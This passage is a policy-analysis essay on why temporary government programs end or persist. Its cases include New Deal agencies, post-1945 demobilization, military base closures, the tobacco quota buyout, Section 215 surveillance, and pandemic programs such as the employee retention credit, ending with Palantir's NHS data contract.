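Governments may close fewer agencies, not more, when deficits are high, as the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) predicts. The model assumes that politicians end an agency only after learning how it performs, and that closing it has costs of its own. Congress can save money immediately by cutting a budget, as it did with the homeland security grants, whereas closing an agency may mean paying to settle contracts and move staff.

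There is also some direct evidence that organized defenders help programs survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment all closed, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes the difference to the endowment's active network of supporting groups. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in what the agencies did. The endowment gives grants across the country, while the Office of Technology Assessment mostly wrote reports for Congress.

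### Do emergency programs end more often than others?

The main studies miss the most important emergency agencies in American history. The government created hundreds of offices and boards for the Depression and the Second World War. Most of them ended before 1973, too early to appear in Kaufman's comparison, and they began before 1946, too early for Lewis's list. Berry and colleagues start later still and count all domestic programs, most of which had nothing to do with an emergency. All three samples end well before the Covid-19 pandemic.

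Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary faced nearly four times the risk of being ended that other agencies did. Agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end in a war year as in peacetime, because presidents reorganized the government to fight. This suggests that an emergency can end existing agencies as well as create new ones.

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) is the closest thing to a study of emergency agencies alone. It tracks the 63 federal organizations created in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thirty percent lasted five years or less, and 32 percent at least fifty. Fifty-four percent ended within 12 years, compared with 49 percent of Lewis's agencies, so emergency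 agencies seem to end early about as often as ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because Boin and colleagues counted every merger or split as an ending.

The eight organizations that gave relief to the poor and unemployed lasted 8.1 years on average, while the rest had lasted an average of 31.3 years by 2007. Boin and colleagues attribute the difference to the relief organizations losing their purpose when the severe poverty and unemployment of the 1930s subsided. This is some of the better evidence that need affects how long a program lasts, because millions of people had received relief and might have defended it. But many of them had found jobs by then and no longer had a stake in it.

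Of the New Deal organizations that ended, 83 percent ended while Democrats held both the presidency and Congress. The party that created an agency can evidently also close it, although Democrats governed for most of the years when these agencies were young.

Sunset clauses made no reliable difference to how long organizations in this group lasted. The eleven with an end date or a fixed budget lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Boin and colleagues suggest that critics may leave an agency alone if they expect it to close anyway. With only eleven cases, the study could have missed a real effect.

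### How did the United States demobilize after 1945?

The United States dismantled most of its war economy within two years of Japan's surrender in August 1945. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million by mid-1947. Federal spending fell from $93 billion in fiscal 1945 to less than $35 billion in fiscal 1947.

Many controls on civilian life ended even faster. The government stopped rationing gasoline the day after Japan's surrender, and meat and butter in November. The War Production Board, which had decided what factories could make, closed that month and passed its remaining controls to a smaller agency. Most price and wage controls lasted another year, and sugar rationing lasted until June 1947.

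Soldiers and their families were the most visible supporters of a quick end. In January 1946, thousands of American troops protested in Manila and other cities because the army had slowed their return home, and relatives sent baby shoes to members of Congress. There were many of them, but each had far more at stake than a taxpayer does.

Many contractors also had good reasons to want the war economy to end. New car sales had been restricted since early 1942 and households had saved heavily, so manufacturers expected large profits from civilian goods. The government had paid for most of the new war plants, so companies had less of their own money tied up in them. The Contract Settlement Act of 1944 promised prompt compensation for cancelled contracts. In Coate and Morris's terms, converting back cost firms little and civilian production was an attractive alternative. Aircraft makers were in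 a worse position because peacetime airline orders could not replace wartime ones. They pressed for more military purchases, and in January 1948 a presidential commission recommended a much larger air force.

Price control had stronger defenders. The Office of Price Administration had tens of thousands of employees and the support of labor unions and consumer groups, and in polls in early 1946 most Americans said they wanted to keep controls. Manufacturers, retailers and meat producers, who could charge more without controls, opposed them. The National Association of Manufacturers spent about $3 million on its campaign against them that year.

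The agency's authority was due to expire in June 1946. Congress passed a weak extension, which President Truman vetoed, so controls lapsed for most of July and prices jumped. Congress then restored many of them. Ranchers held back their cattle until controls ended, leaving butchers with little to sell shortly before the midterm elections. Truman lifted controls on meat in October. In November, days after Republicans won both chambers, he ended nearly all the rest. Consumers had more at stake in total, but the producers were better organized, as Olson would predict. Concentrated interests can therefore help end a program as well as preserve it.

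The return to peacetime government was incomplete. Federal rent control continued into the 1950s, and employers still withhold income tax from wages, as Congress first required in 1943. The draft lapsed in March 1947 but returned fifteen months later. Federal spending in fiscal 1948, adjusted for inflation, was nearly twice its 1940 level. But more than a third of that spending went to veterans' benefits and interest on the debt, which the government owed because of the war and would have had to pay without a lobby to justify it.

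### Base closures: voting on the whole list

Military bases are hard to close because each one supports jobs in a particular district. Legislators can trade votes to protect each other's bases, and if enough do, every base survives. A 1977 law also required studies and advance notice to Congress before a large closure, and the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade afterward.

In 1988 Congress agreed to let an independent commission choose. The version it adopted in 1990 works in several steps:

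1. The Defense Department proposes a list of closures, using published criteria and a forecast of the forces it will need.
2. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and adds or removes names.
3. The president accepts or rejects the entire list, and can send it back once for changes.
4. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against the whole list within a set period.

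This makes it much harder to trade votes. Legislators whose bases are not on the list gain nothing by rejecting it, and their own bases might appear on the next one. The procedure also reverses the usual advantage of existing policy, because closures go ahead if Congress does nothing. To stop them, a base's defenders must win in both chambers and probably override a veto.

The first four rounds of base closures, between 1988 and 1995, closed 97 major bases. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to block the fifth round. Members from affected districts could vote for the resolution, knowing it would fail, and tell voters they had fought the closures.

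Defenders still had some influence. In 2005 towns lobbied the commission instead of Congress, and it removed Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota and the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, from the Pentagon's list of bases to close. That round also cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, which gave opponents a reasonable argument against another. The commission can overrule the defenders of individual bases only if Congress first passes a law authorizing a new series of rounds, and during the 2010s Congress repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for one.

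The Pentagon's support was essential, because without an agency that wanted closures there would have been no list to vote on. The Pentagon had fewer troops after the Cold War and wanted to spend money on forces and equipment instead of maintaining buildings it no longer needed. Dunleavy's account of officials fits this better than Niskanen's simplest one, because the officials were willing to give up part of their organization to improve the rest.

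### The tobacco buyout: compensating the losers

American tobacco quotas began in the Depression's farm programs. Under a 1938 law, the government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell and supported the price. Quotas became valuable, and owners could rent them out or, in many cases, sell them. By 2004 many quota owners no longer grew tobacco. Others had paid for their quotas and would have lost that money if the program had ended without compensation, a problem Tullock called the transitional gains trap.

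Congress ended the tobacco quota system in October 2004 by buying out the quotas. Over ten years, quota owners received $7 per pound of quota and the people who grew the tobacco received $3. Someone who owned and farmed a quota of 10,000 pounds was entitled to $100,000, or $10,000 a year. If the owner rented the quota to a neighbor, the owner got $70,000 and the neighbor got $30,000. The total came to roughly $10 billion.

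Cigarette makers and importers paid for the buyout through a special charge, but they stood to gain because ending quotas and price supports would make American tobacco cheaper. Tobacco prices fell by about a fifth the following year. Smokers probably bore some of the charge through higher cigarette prices, and they were too scattered to have much influence over the terms.

Fernandez and Rodrik worried that governments might break promises of compensation. The tobacco buyout dealt with this by giving each recipient a contract with the government. Recipients who didn't want to wait could sell their contracts to a bank for a lump sum, which also gave banks a reason to object if Congress tried to stop the payments.

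Growers became more willing to sell their quotas as the quotas lost value. Between 1997 and 2004, falling sales of American tobacco led the government to cut quotas by roughly half, and growers expected more cuts. A buyout would have been harder to arrange, and more expensive, while the program was thriving.

The tobacco buyout still ended government production controls and price supports, and the number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007. But paying people to give up a privilege may encourage others to seek one in the hope of a later buyout. A buyout can also cost so much that the public saves little.

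### Section 215: a deadline and divided defenders

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the government obtain business records for terrorism investigations. From 2006, a secret court interpreted it as allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said.

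The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. The following month, the House came within twelve votes of cutting off its funding. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program.

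Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Senate leaders wanted to renew it unchanged but didn't have the votes. Senator Rand Paul, who would later block the chemical-facility program, used Senate rules to prevent a short extension, and the authority lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed Section 215 but ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to obtain those connected to a particular suspect.

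This was a partial rollback, and it had organized support. Google, Apple, Microsoft and other technology companies had formed a coalition to press for limits on surveillance, partly because foreign customers no longer trusted them with their data. Civil liberties groups supplied the legal arguments. The phone companies earned little from the program and had no strong reason to defend it. The intelligence agencies accepted the new law, which let them keep most of what they wanted and avoid another lapse.

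In 2018 the NSA deleted hundreds of millions of records it had collected under the replacement program because phone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system early in 2019. The watchdog board later found that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and led to only one significant investigation.

Congress postponed the next expiration date to March 15, 2020. That month the House passed a renewal by 278 votes to 136, but the Senate did not act in time and the authority lapsed again. In May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. The Justice Department opposed the amendments because they would weaken its powers. President Trump threatened a veto because he was angry about the FBI's mistakes in obtaining surveillance orders against a former campaign adviser of his. Many progressive Democrats thought the bill allowed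 too much surveillance, and House leaders cancelled the vote on it.

Majorities in both chambers had voted to renew Section 215 in some form, but the chambers could not agree on a bill that the president would sign. If the section had been permanent, the same disagreement would have kept it in force. The lapse left the government with a narrower power to obtain certain business records, though investigations begun before the deadline could continue under the old rules. Investigators could also still use other surveillance laws, which made the loss easier to accept.

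### Who stood to gain from the ending?

In each of these cases, someone with more at stake than an ordinary taxpayer wanted the program to end or change.

| What ended | Main defenders | Who stood to gain | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime price control | Its agency, unions, consumer groups | Manufacturers, retailers and meat producers | Rent control |
| Military bases | Towns and their legislators | The Pentagon, which wanted the money for other uses | The military's work, at other bases |
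| Tobacco quotas | Quota owners and growers | Cigarette makers, and quota owners once they were paid | Tobacco growing, on fewer farms |
| Bulk phone records | Intelligence agencies and their allies in Congress | Technology companies that needed customers' trust | Targeted surveillance |

This supports the part of Becker's argument that depends on organized opponents. With military bases and tobacco, the pressure for change came partly from the programs' own constituencies. The Pentagon no longer wanted all its bases, and many tobacco quota owners preferred cash to a shrinking quota. An iron triangle is much weaker when one of its members would be better off without the program.

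Politicians can also gain credit for closing an agency, even if the public gains nothing from it. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, to make their mark. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements performed no better. Lewis's finding about changes of party may partly reflect the same motive.

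These four cases all ended in some form of rollback, so they can't show how often people succeed in ending a program when they would benefit. The groups that wanted to repeal the telephone tax, which was permanent by then, failed even though they faced no organized opponent. The chemical-facility program had a sunset clause, and it ended even though almost nobody stood to gain from its ending.

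## Which pandemic programs were extended, and did lobbying decide it?

The programs discussed so far began in different emergencies, sometimes decades apart, so it is hard to separate the effect of a program's defenders, however strong, from that of the politics of its time. The Covid-19 pandemic allows a closer comparison. In about a year, Congress began or greatly enlarged four temporary programs: a tax credit for parents, a subsidy for health insurance, Medicare coverage of remote appointments, and a tax credit for employers. Very different people defended them. Other countries also had pandemic programs, including a data contract in England's health service and the algorithm that graded English students in 2020, but American disclosure law makes it easier to see who lobbied for what.

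The disclosures are less useful for tracking money. An organization reports one total each quarter and lists the subjects it lobbied on. The American Hospital Association spends more than $20 million a year on lobbying, but its reports don't show how much went to lobbying on insurance subsidies and how much to telehealth. The total roughly shows spending on a single program only when it comes from a small firm with few other interests.

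### The child tax credit

Before the pandemic, parents could claim a child tax credit of up to $2,000 a year for each child, though those with very low earnings got little or nothing. The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 raised the credit for one year to $3,600 for a child under six and $3,000 for an older one, and made the full amount available even to parents with no income. From July to December, the Treasury sent roughly 35 million families half of the money in monthly payments. The expansion cost more than $100 billion.

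Children's charities and anti-poverty groups defended the larger credit. Parents had a lot to lose, but no family would have paid for a national campaign to keep $2,600, and six monthly payments gave them little time to organize. In November 2021 the House passed a one-year extension as part of a much larger bill. Democrats held half the seats in the Senate and no Republican supported the bill, so it needed every Democratic vote. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it, objecting to its cost and saying he wanted the credit to go only to parents who worked.

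The expanded child tax credit lapsed at the end of 2021, even though families still needed it. The child poverty rate rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022, by the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits. Other pandemic aid ended around the same time, so the credit's lapse was not the only cause.

Congress kept the ordinary child tax credit. In July 2025 it extended the version from a 2017 tax law, according to the Congressional Research Service, and parents can now claim up to $2,200 per child. The monthly payments have not returned, and the poorest families again get less than the full amount.

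### The health-insurance premium credits

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave people who buy their own insurance a tax credit toward the premium, which the government usually pays straight to the insurer. The American Rescue Plan Act made this credit larger and removed its income limit, so nobody had to spend more than 8.5 percent of their income on a standard plan. Suppose a 60-year-old earns $65,000 and a standard plan costs $14,000 a year. With the larger credit, she pays $5,525 and the government pays $8,475. Under the original rules, she earns slightly too much to qualify and pays the full $14,000.

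The enhanced credits were due to end after 2022, but in August 2022 Democrats extended them through 2025. Enrollment in the insurance marketplaces rose from about 12 million people in 2021 to about 24 million in 2025. By then the credits had the kind of defenders that public choice theorists would expect to win. Insurers received the money directly, hospitals had fewer patients who couldn't pay, and millions of people could see on their bills what they stood to lose. In polls in late 2025, about three quarters of Americans wanted Congress to extend the credits.

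Democrats forced a 43-day government shutdown over the enhanced ACA credits, and President Trump floated a compromise but withdrew it after conservatives objected, Fortune (2026) reported. In December 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 for a three-year extension, with four Republicans in favor, but the bill needed 60 votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Enhanced ACA Credits Poised to End After Senate Votes* (2025). The credits expired on December 31. A week later the House passed its own three-year extension with 230 votes, after 17 Republicans joined Democrats to force the issue, according to CBS News. The Senate did not follow, and talks on a compromise petered out, according to Talking Points Memo's *5 Points on the Impact of Congress Letting ACA Subsidies Expire*.

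The expiry affected about 22 million people, whose premium payments were set to rise by an average of 114 percent, according to Health Capital Topics' *ACA Subsidy Extension Update*. The original 2010 credits, which have an income limit, remain in place.

In 2022 Democrats extended the enhanced credits without a single Republican vote, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Insurers, hospitals and patients wanted the credits at least as much in 2025, but by then Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. Most Republicans objected to the cost, which the Congressional Budget Office put at about $350 billion over ten years if Congress made the credits permanent. Because the program and its defenders were much the same both times, this is some of the clearer evidence in the four cases on whether lobbying decided the outcome.

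### Medicare's telehealth rules

Before 2020, Medicare generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and traveled to a clinic to take the call. In March 2020, Congress let the government suspend those limits. Patients anywhere could take the call at home, and more kinds of practitioners could bill for it. Medicare paid for about 840,000 remote visits in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020.

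Hospitals, doctors' groups, telehealth companies and many smaller professions have asked Congress to keep the new rules. ASHA (2026), which represents speech therapists and audiologists, credited the latest extension to "sustained advocacy" by the association and its members. Lobbies have an incentive to claim credit, and Congress would probably have extended the rules without the speech therapists. But because so many professions were involved, legislators in both parties had constituents who wanted the rules kept, and no large group stood to gain from ending them.

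Congress has still never made the rules permanent. It has extended them several times, usually by adding them to large spending bills, as AADSM's *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027* explains. The rules therefore lapse whenever such a bill is late, as they did during the shutdown of October and November 2025 and again on January 30, 2026. Congress restored them both times and covered the gap retroactively. President Trump signed the current extension on February 3, 2026, and it lasts through December 31, 2027, according to McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*.

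Short extensions appear to cost less because budget officials estimate the cost of a permanent program over ten years but count only the months a temporary one will run. They also make the program's defenders return to Congress for each renewal, which suits legislators who like being lobbied. A bill to make the telehealth rules permanent, the CONNECT for Health Act, has supporters in both parties but has not passed.

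### The employee retention credit

Congress created the employee retention credit in March 2020 to help employers keep paying their workers. At first an employer qualified if a government order had fully or partly suspended its business, or if its sales had fallen by more than half. It could claim up to $5,000 per worker for the year. Companies that took a Paycheck Protection Program loan, which the government usually forgave, could not claim the credit, and most small businesses preferred the loan.

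In December 2020 Congress changed the rules, partly retroactively. Businesses with forgiven loans could claim the credit for 2020 as well as 2021, though not for wages counted toward loan forgiveness. For 2021, a fall in sales of more than 20 percent was enough to qualify, and the credit rose to as much as $7,000 per worker a quarter. A company that qualified throughout could eventually claim up to $26,000 per worker.

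Most employers claimed the credit on their quarterly employment tax returns, and by then they had already filed the returns for the first three quarters of 2020. To get the money for those quarters they had to amend the returns, and many owners didn't know they could. This created a market for promoters, firms that found possible claimants and prepared the paperwork for a share of the refund, often about 25%. A restaurant with 20 workers that qualified for the full amount would receive $520,000 and owe its promoter $130,000.

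The rules also made doubtful claims attractive. Businesses did not have to state on the tax form which of the two conditions they had met. Until July 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not impose its usual penalty for an excessive refund claim, because that penalty applied only to income tax and this was a credit against employment tax. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026) explains that if the IRS caught an erroneous claim before paying it, the only likely consequence was a refusal. Even with a one-in-ten chance of being paid, the same restaurant's claim would be worth $39,000 on average after the fee. The restaurant might later have to repay the refund, but the promoter would already have its share.

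In November 2021 Congress ended the credit early, cancelling it for nearly all wages paid after September of that year. But employers could still file claims for earlier quarters, in most cases until April 2024 for 2020 and April 2025 for 2021, and a very large number did. By March 2022 the number of questionable claims flagged by the IRS for examination had risen more than a hundredfold. The Congressional Budget Office first expected the credit to cost $55 billion, and later $85 billion, but by June 2025 it had cost $283 billion. About 83 percent of the refunds went out in 2022 or later, when unemployment was already back to its pre-pandemic level.

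Nobody knows how much of this money went to businesses that did not qualify. The law required an estimate, but the Treasury argued in August 2022 that an estimate would be of little use because the programs would soon finish paying. GAO found that the IRS paid about $183 billion more in claims after that fiscal year ended.

#### Who fought to keep the claims open?

In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new Employee Retention Credit claims because so many looked improper. Innovation Refunds, a promoter that had handled claims for more than 26,000 businesses, laid off 155 people. Tax Notes' *ERC Adviser Spends Over Half a Million Lobbying Congress* (2023) reports that the firm had hired lobbyists that March and spent $540,000 on them by the end of September. Even if it had earned only $10,000 from each client, its fees would have totaled $260 million, nearly 500 times its lobbying spending,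 so it easily met Olson's condition for a firm to lobby alone.

Innovation Refunds lobbied for a bill to restore the credit for the last quarter of 2021, and its chief executive proposed a permanent version that would pay businesses after any disaster. He told Tax Notes that the lobbying was not self-serving because such incentives would help other businesses. The firm's lobbyists included a former chief counsel to a Senate majority leader, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Innovation Refunds LLC*. ProPublica's *Lobbying by E.J. Saad Law Firm* shows that the law firm also hired lobbyists solely to work on the credit, including two former congressional chiefs of staff.

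The Coalition to Preserve American Jobs brought together claimants and suppliers, with founding members representing franchises, theaters, caterers, gyms, vending companies and payroll services. It demanded that the IRS start processing claims again and argued that fraud was rare, citing only 252 cases identified by the IRS out of 3.6 million claims. But those cases were criminal investigations, so the figure left out claims that were wrong without being criminal. In a 2024 review of its backlog, the IRS judged that only 10 to 20 percent of the claims carried a low risk of error. But the coalition was right that honest businesses were suffering. The *Annual Report to Congress 2024* (2024) from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office inside the IRS that speaks for taxpayers, put the handling of the credit first on its list of serious problems.

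#### Did the promoters win?

The promoters got almost nothing they openly asked for. Congress never passed the bill to restore the credit for the last quarter of 2021, and it never made the credit permanent. Fortune (2024) reported that the credit had little support left in Congress by January 2024. That month the House voted 357 to 70 for a bill that would have rejected every claim filed after January 31, 2024, and used the savings to pay for a larger child tax credit and tax breaks for businesses.

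Claims continued because the bill failed in the Senate, where most Republicans opposed it, mainly over the child tax credit. In April 2024 the head of the IRS told senators that the agency was still receiving about 20,000 new claims a week, according to WICPA, a Wisconsin accountants' association. The dispute over payments to parents, in which the promoters had no obvious part, therefore gave them at least another year. Parents lost the money that ending the claims would have provided.

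Promoters may have had more influence on the law that Congress passed in July 2025. Early drafts would again have rejected all claims filed after January 2024, but the final version rejected only unpaid claims for the last two quarters of 2021. RSM (2025), an accounting firm, expected the final version to have little effect. According to Covington (2025), the final law also dropped a House provision that would have let the IRS reopen older claims after its deadline to demand repayment had passed. Lobbying may explain these changes, but senators may also have thought it unfair to cancel claims that were legal when employers filed them.

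In December 2024, President Trump chose Billy Long, a former congressman from Missouri, to head the IRS. ProPublica later reported that Long had brought in customers for at least two firms that marketed the credit. The Senate confirmed him in June 2025, and Trump removed him less than two months later. The law that penalized promoters took effect while Long ran the agency.

The IRS says about 41,000 claims were still open at the end of 2025. That had fallen to 17,300 by the week ending August 1, 2026, according to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert. Employers can no longer file new claims, but they have two years to sue after the IRS refuses one. The agency sent out 28,000 refusals in the summer of 2024 alone, and Bloomberg Government's *Pandemic Credit Refund Suits Expected to Surge as Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that a growing number of employers are considering suing. Accountants and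 lawyers who once helped clients apply for the credit can now charge to defend those clients' claims.

### Did the best-defended programs survive?

| Program | Start and size | Main beneficiaries | Defenders and disclosed lobbying | Extensions and lapses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded child tax credit | March 2021; more than $100 billion for one year | Parents, especially poor ones | Children's and anti-poverty groups; no separate spending total | Lapsed at the end of 2021 | Expansion gone; ordinary credit of up to $2,200 per child |
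| Enhanced premium credits | March 2021; about 22 million people by 2025 | People who buy their own insurance | Insurers, hospitals and patients; no separate spending total | Extended in 2022; lapsed at the end of 2025 | Expired, and talks on reviving them failed; the 2010 credits remain |
| Medicare telehealth rules | March 2020; nearly 53 million visits that year | Medicare patients and those who treat them | Hospitals and many health professions; no separate spending total | Extended several times; two short lapses | In force through December 31, 2027 |
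| Employee retention credit | March 2020; $283 billion | Employers, and promoters who took a share | Trade groups and promoters; one promoter spent $540,000 in nine months of 2023 | Extended and enlarged; ended early in 2021, but old claims continued | Closed to new claims; 17,300 open in August 2026 |

Olson's theory correctly predicts two of the four outcomes. Telehealth survived, with organized professions behind it and no organized opponent. The child tax credit, whose millions of beneficiaries were unorganized, lapsed.

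The premium credits are the clearest case where the theory fails. They had rich and experienced defenders, grateful beneficiaries and almost five years to build support, yet they lapsed as the child tax credit had. The defenders may have been overstretched, because in 2025 hospitals and insurers were also fighting large cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. That would help explain why they lost, but if we add such exceptions after the fact, the theory can fit almost any result.

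The employee retention credit created an industry that lobbied to keep it, as public choice theorists would have predicted and much as LaPira found in homeland security. But most of the payments resulted from causes those theorists would not have predicted, namely rules that Congress wrote before the industry was large, paper forms that the IRS processed by hand, and a deadline that nobody managed to move up. The lobbying probably made a small difference at the end.

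Cost and bipartisan support explain these outcomes at least as well as lobbying does. Making the child tax credit expansion permanent would have cost roughly $1.6 trillion over ten years, and making the premium credits permanent about $350 billion. Of the three measures, Congress kept only the telehealth rules, which cost a few billion dollars for a two-year extension. Telehealth was also the only one with broad support in both parties, so it may not have needed much lobbying.

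Popularity is a less reliable guide to which programs lasted. About half of respondents in several polls supported extending the child tax credit, and a large majority of the public wanted to keep the premium credits, but both ended.

With only four cases, we can't separate explanations that vary together, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a factor isn't sufficient by itself. The premium credits show that neither strong lobbying nor wide public support guarantees renewal when a program has an end date and the party in power opposes it.

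### Did Operation Warp Speed's partnerships last?

Denkyirah and March argued in the 2025 symposium on Higgs's ratchet that the working relationships built for Operation Warp Speed had outlasted the emergency. A few months later, on August 5, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that it was ending mRNA vaccine development at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), its office for defenses against epidemics and biological attacks. mRNA vaccines, which include Moderna's and Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccines, carry genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless part of a virus.

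The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). The department cancelled a contract with Moderna and a Texas university for a bird flu vaccine, rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, and changed a joint project with AstraZeneca. All four companies had been Warp Speed developers. Some projects in their final stages continued, and the decision did not affect the department's mRNA work outside BARDA.

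The list partly supports Denkyirah and March. Five years after Warp Speed began, the same companies were still working with the same office or asking it for money. But BARDA was created in 2006 and agreed to fund a Moderna Zika vaccine in 2016. Some of these relationships would probably have existed without Covid-19, so they wouldn't be examples of Higgs's ratchet, which covers only what a crisis added.

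The cancellations are harder to reconcile with the idea that such partnerships protect themselves. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, made the decision after months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, as The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reported. His department said that mRNA vaccines did not work well against respiratory infections, which most vaccine researchers disputed. Becker's model allows for organized opponents but assumes that they want money, whereas these activists had no contract to win and were acting on belief. The companies also lacked the ally they most needed, because the agency's leader had joined the activists.

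The companies had little reason to fight hard. The projects averaged about $23 million, while Pfizer's 2024 revenue was more than $60 billion, and Pfizer also had drug prices and tariffs to discuss with the same administration. Tiba Biotech, a small firm that lost its contract, had more at stake but much less to spend. The people who might one day need a bird flu vaccine were in an even weaker position, because they couldn't know they would need it.

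The federal government kept paying for pandemic vaccines, but several companies that had supplied them during the emergency lost their role. In May 2025 the department had announced a program, reportedly worth about $500 million, to develop such vaccines from whole inactivated viruses using government-owned technology.

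## What happened when governments tried to drop AI and data suppliers they relied on?

When the American government cancelled vaccine projects in 2025, no hospital had to change how it worked right away. Replacing software that staff use every day is more disruptive, and the supplier may understand the system better than the government does. In 2026, British ministers decided to keep Palantir, an American data software company that had entered England's health service during the pandemic, for at least two more years. The same year, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and removed it within months.

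### From a £1 offer to a national contract

In March 2020 Palantir offered to help England's National Health Service (NHS) manage the pandemic for £1. Its main product, Foundry, connects an organization's records from separate systems. NHS England, which oversees the service, used Foundry to manage ventilators and protective equipment and later to help deliver vaccines. Foxglove, a British campaign group, and the news site openDemocracy exposed the £1 deal that year.

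The NHS soon began paying Palantir, which won a £23 million contract to manage Covid data, and NHS England extended Foundry to several other parts of the service, according to Computing's *'Stitch-up': NHS England awards Palantir £25m contract in closed process*. Tech Monitor's *UK companies take on Palantir for £480m NHS data contract* mentions a contract of almost the same value for help with cancer waiting lists. If they are the same contract, Palantir was already doing work that would continue after the emergency.

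Dark (2026) argues in *Palantir’s UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* that Palantir uses cheap first contracts to win expensive later ones. Martha Dark works for Foxglove, but the government's own chief commercial officer made a similar complaint in 2023, saying that offering a service for little or nothing to gain a foothold went against the principles of public procurement. The tactic makes commercial sense if the supplier expects a high switching cost, which is the money and time the customer would lose by replacing it.

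In June 2023, without open competition, NHS England gave Palantir a 12-month, £25 million contract to move its existing projects into a planned system called the Federated Data Platform. Palantir was still bidding to supply the platform itself, so doctors and campaigners complained that the deal gave it an unfair advantage. A group of British companies that was also bidding claimed it could do the work for less.

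A group led by Palantir won the contract for the NHS's Federated Data Platform in November 2023. Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS’s Federated Data Platform* described it as the NHS's largest IT contract with a private supplier. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, though early reports gave the tender's figure of £480 million. A week before the award, the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, wrote to the health secretary that it had "no faith" in the platform or the tendering process.

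The platform connects to the systems that hospitals already use and lets staff see the data from those systems in one place. Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing, gives the example of scheduling surgery, where staff may need to check several systems to find out what a patient needs and which operating theater is free. Each hospital trust, an organization that runs one or more hospitals, has its own version of the platform and controls the data in it.

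By 2023 Palantir's work for the NHS had changed from tracking ventilators to scheduling surgery, much as the War Finance Corporation moved from war industries to farm loans. But the NHS had struggled to connect its records long before Covid-19, and it put the new platform out to tender. The pandemic gave Palantir a head start, but it is a weaker explanation for why the platform exists.

### The campaign to end the contract in 2027

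NHS England committed to only three years of its contract with Palantir, from March 2024 to March 2027. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, it could then extend the contract by two years, and then by one year twice, up to March 2031. The 2027 date was the end of the committed term, when ministers had to choose whether to continue, although MPs and journalists called it a break clause. Palantir needed a new decision in its favor, much like the defenders of a program with a sunset clause.

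Some opponents of the contract objected to Palantir's work for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, or to its co-founder Peter Thiel, who had compared British affection for the NHS to Stockholm syndrome. Others doubted that the software worked, or worried that the health service would become dependent on one foreign company.

The UK Parliament motion *Palantir and the NHS* (2026) condemned the lack of scrutiny of the contract. It called on the government to publish its correspondence with Palantir and with Lord Mandelson, a former Labour minister whose lobbying firm, Global Counsel, had worked for the company. Sixty MPs signed the motion, starting in February 2026. Such motions rarely lead to a vote, but they show ministers how many MPs care about an issue.

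MPs debated the NHS Federated Data Platform (FDP) on April 16. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said in his opening speech that there was still time to correct a series of mistakes, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026). His colleague Gideon Amos complained that ministers sign big contracts with assurances about patients' data, and that the contracts later turn into something quite different. The health minister Zubir Ahmed defended the platform, which he said would remain an important part of NHS care, but he did not defend its supplier. He said "who contracts with the FDP will be open to question".

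Some NHS data specialists had drawn the same distinction a year earlier. In *Letter from Chief Data and Analytical Officers' Network (CDAON) to NHS England* (Farr, 2025), the network's chair said it was important not to confuse the need for the platform with the choice of company to provide it.

Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further on June 3, urging the government to leave the contract in 2027 and either build a replacement itself or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It did not ask the NHS to stop connecting its data. The Doctors' Association UK welcomed the report.

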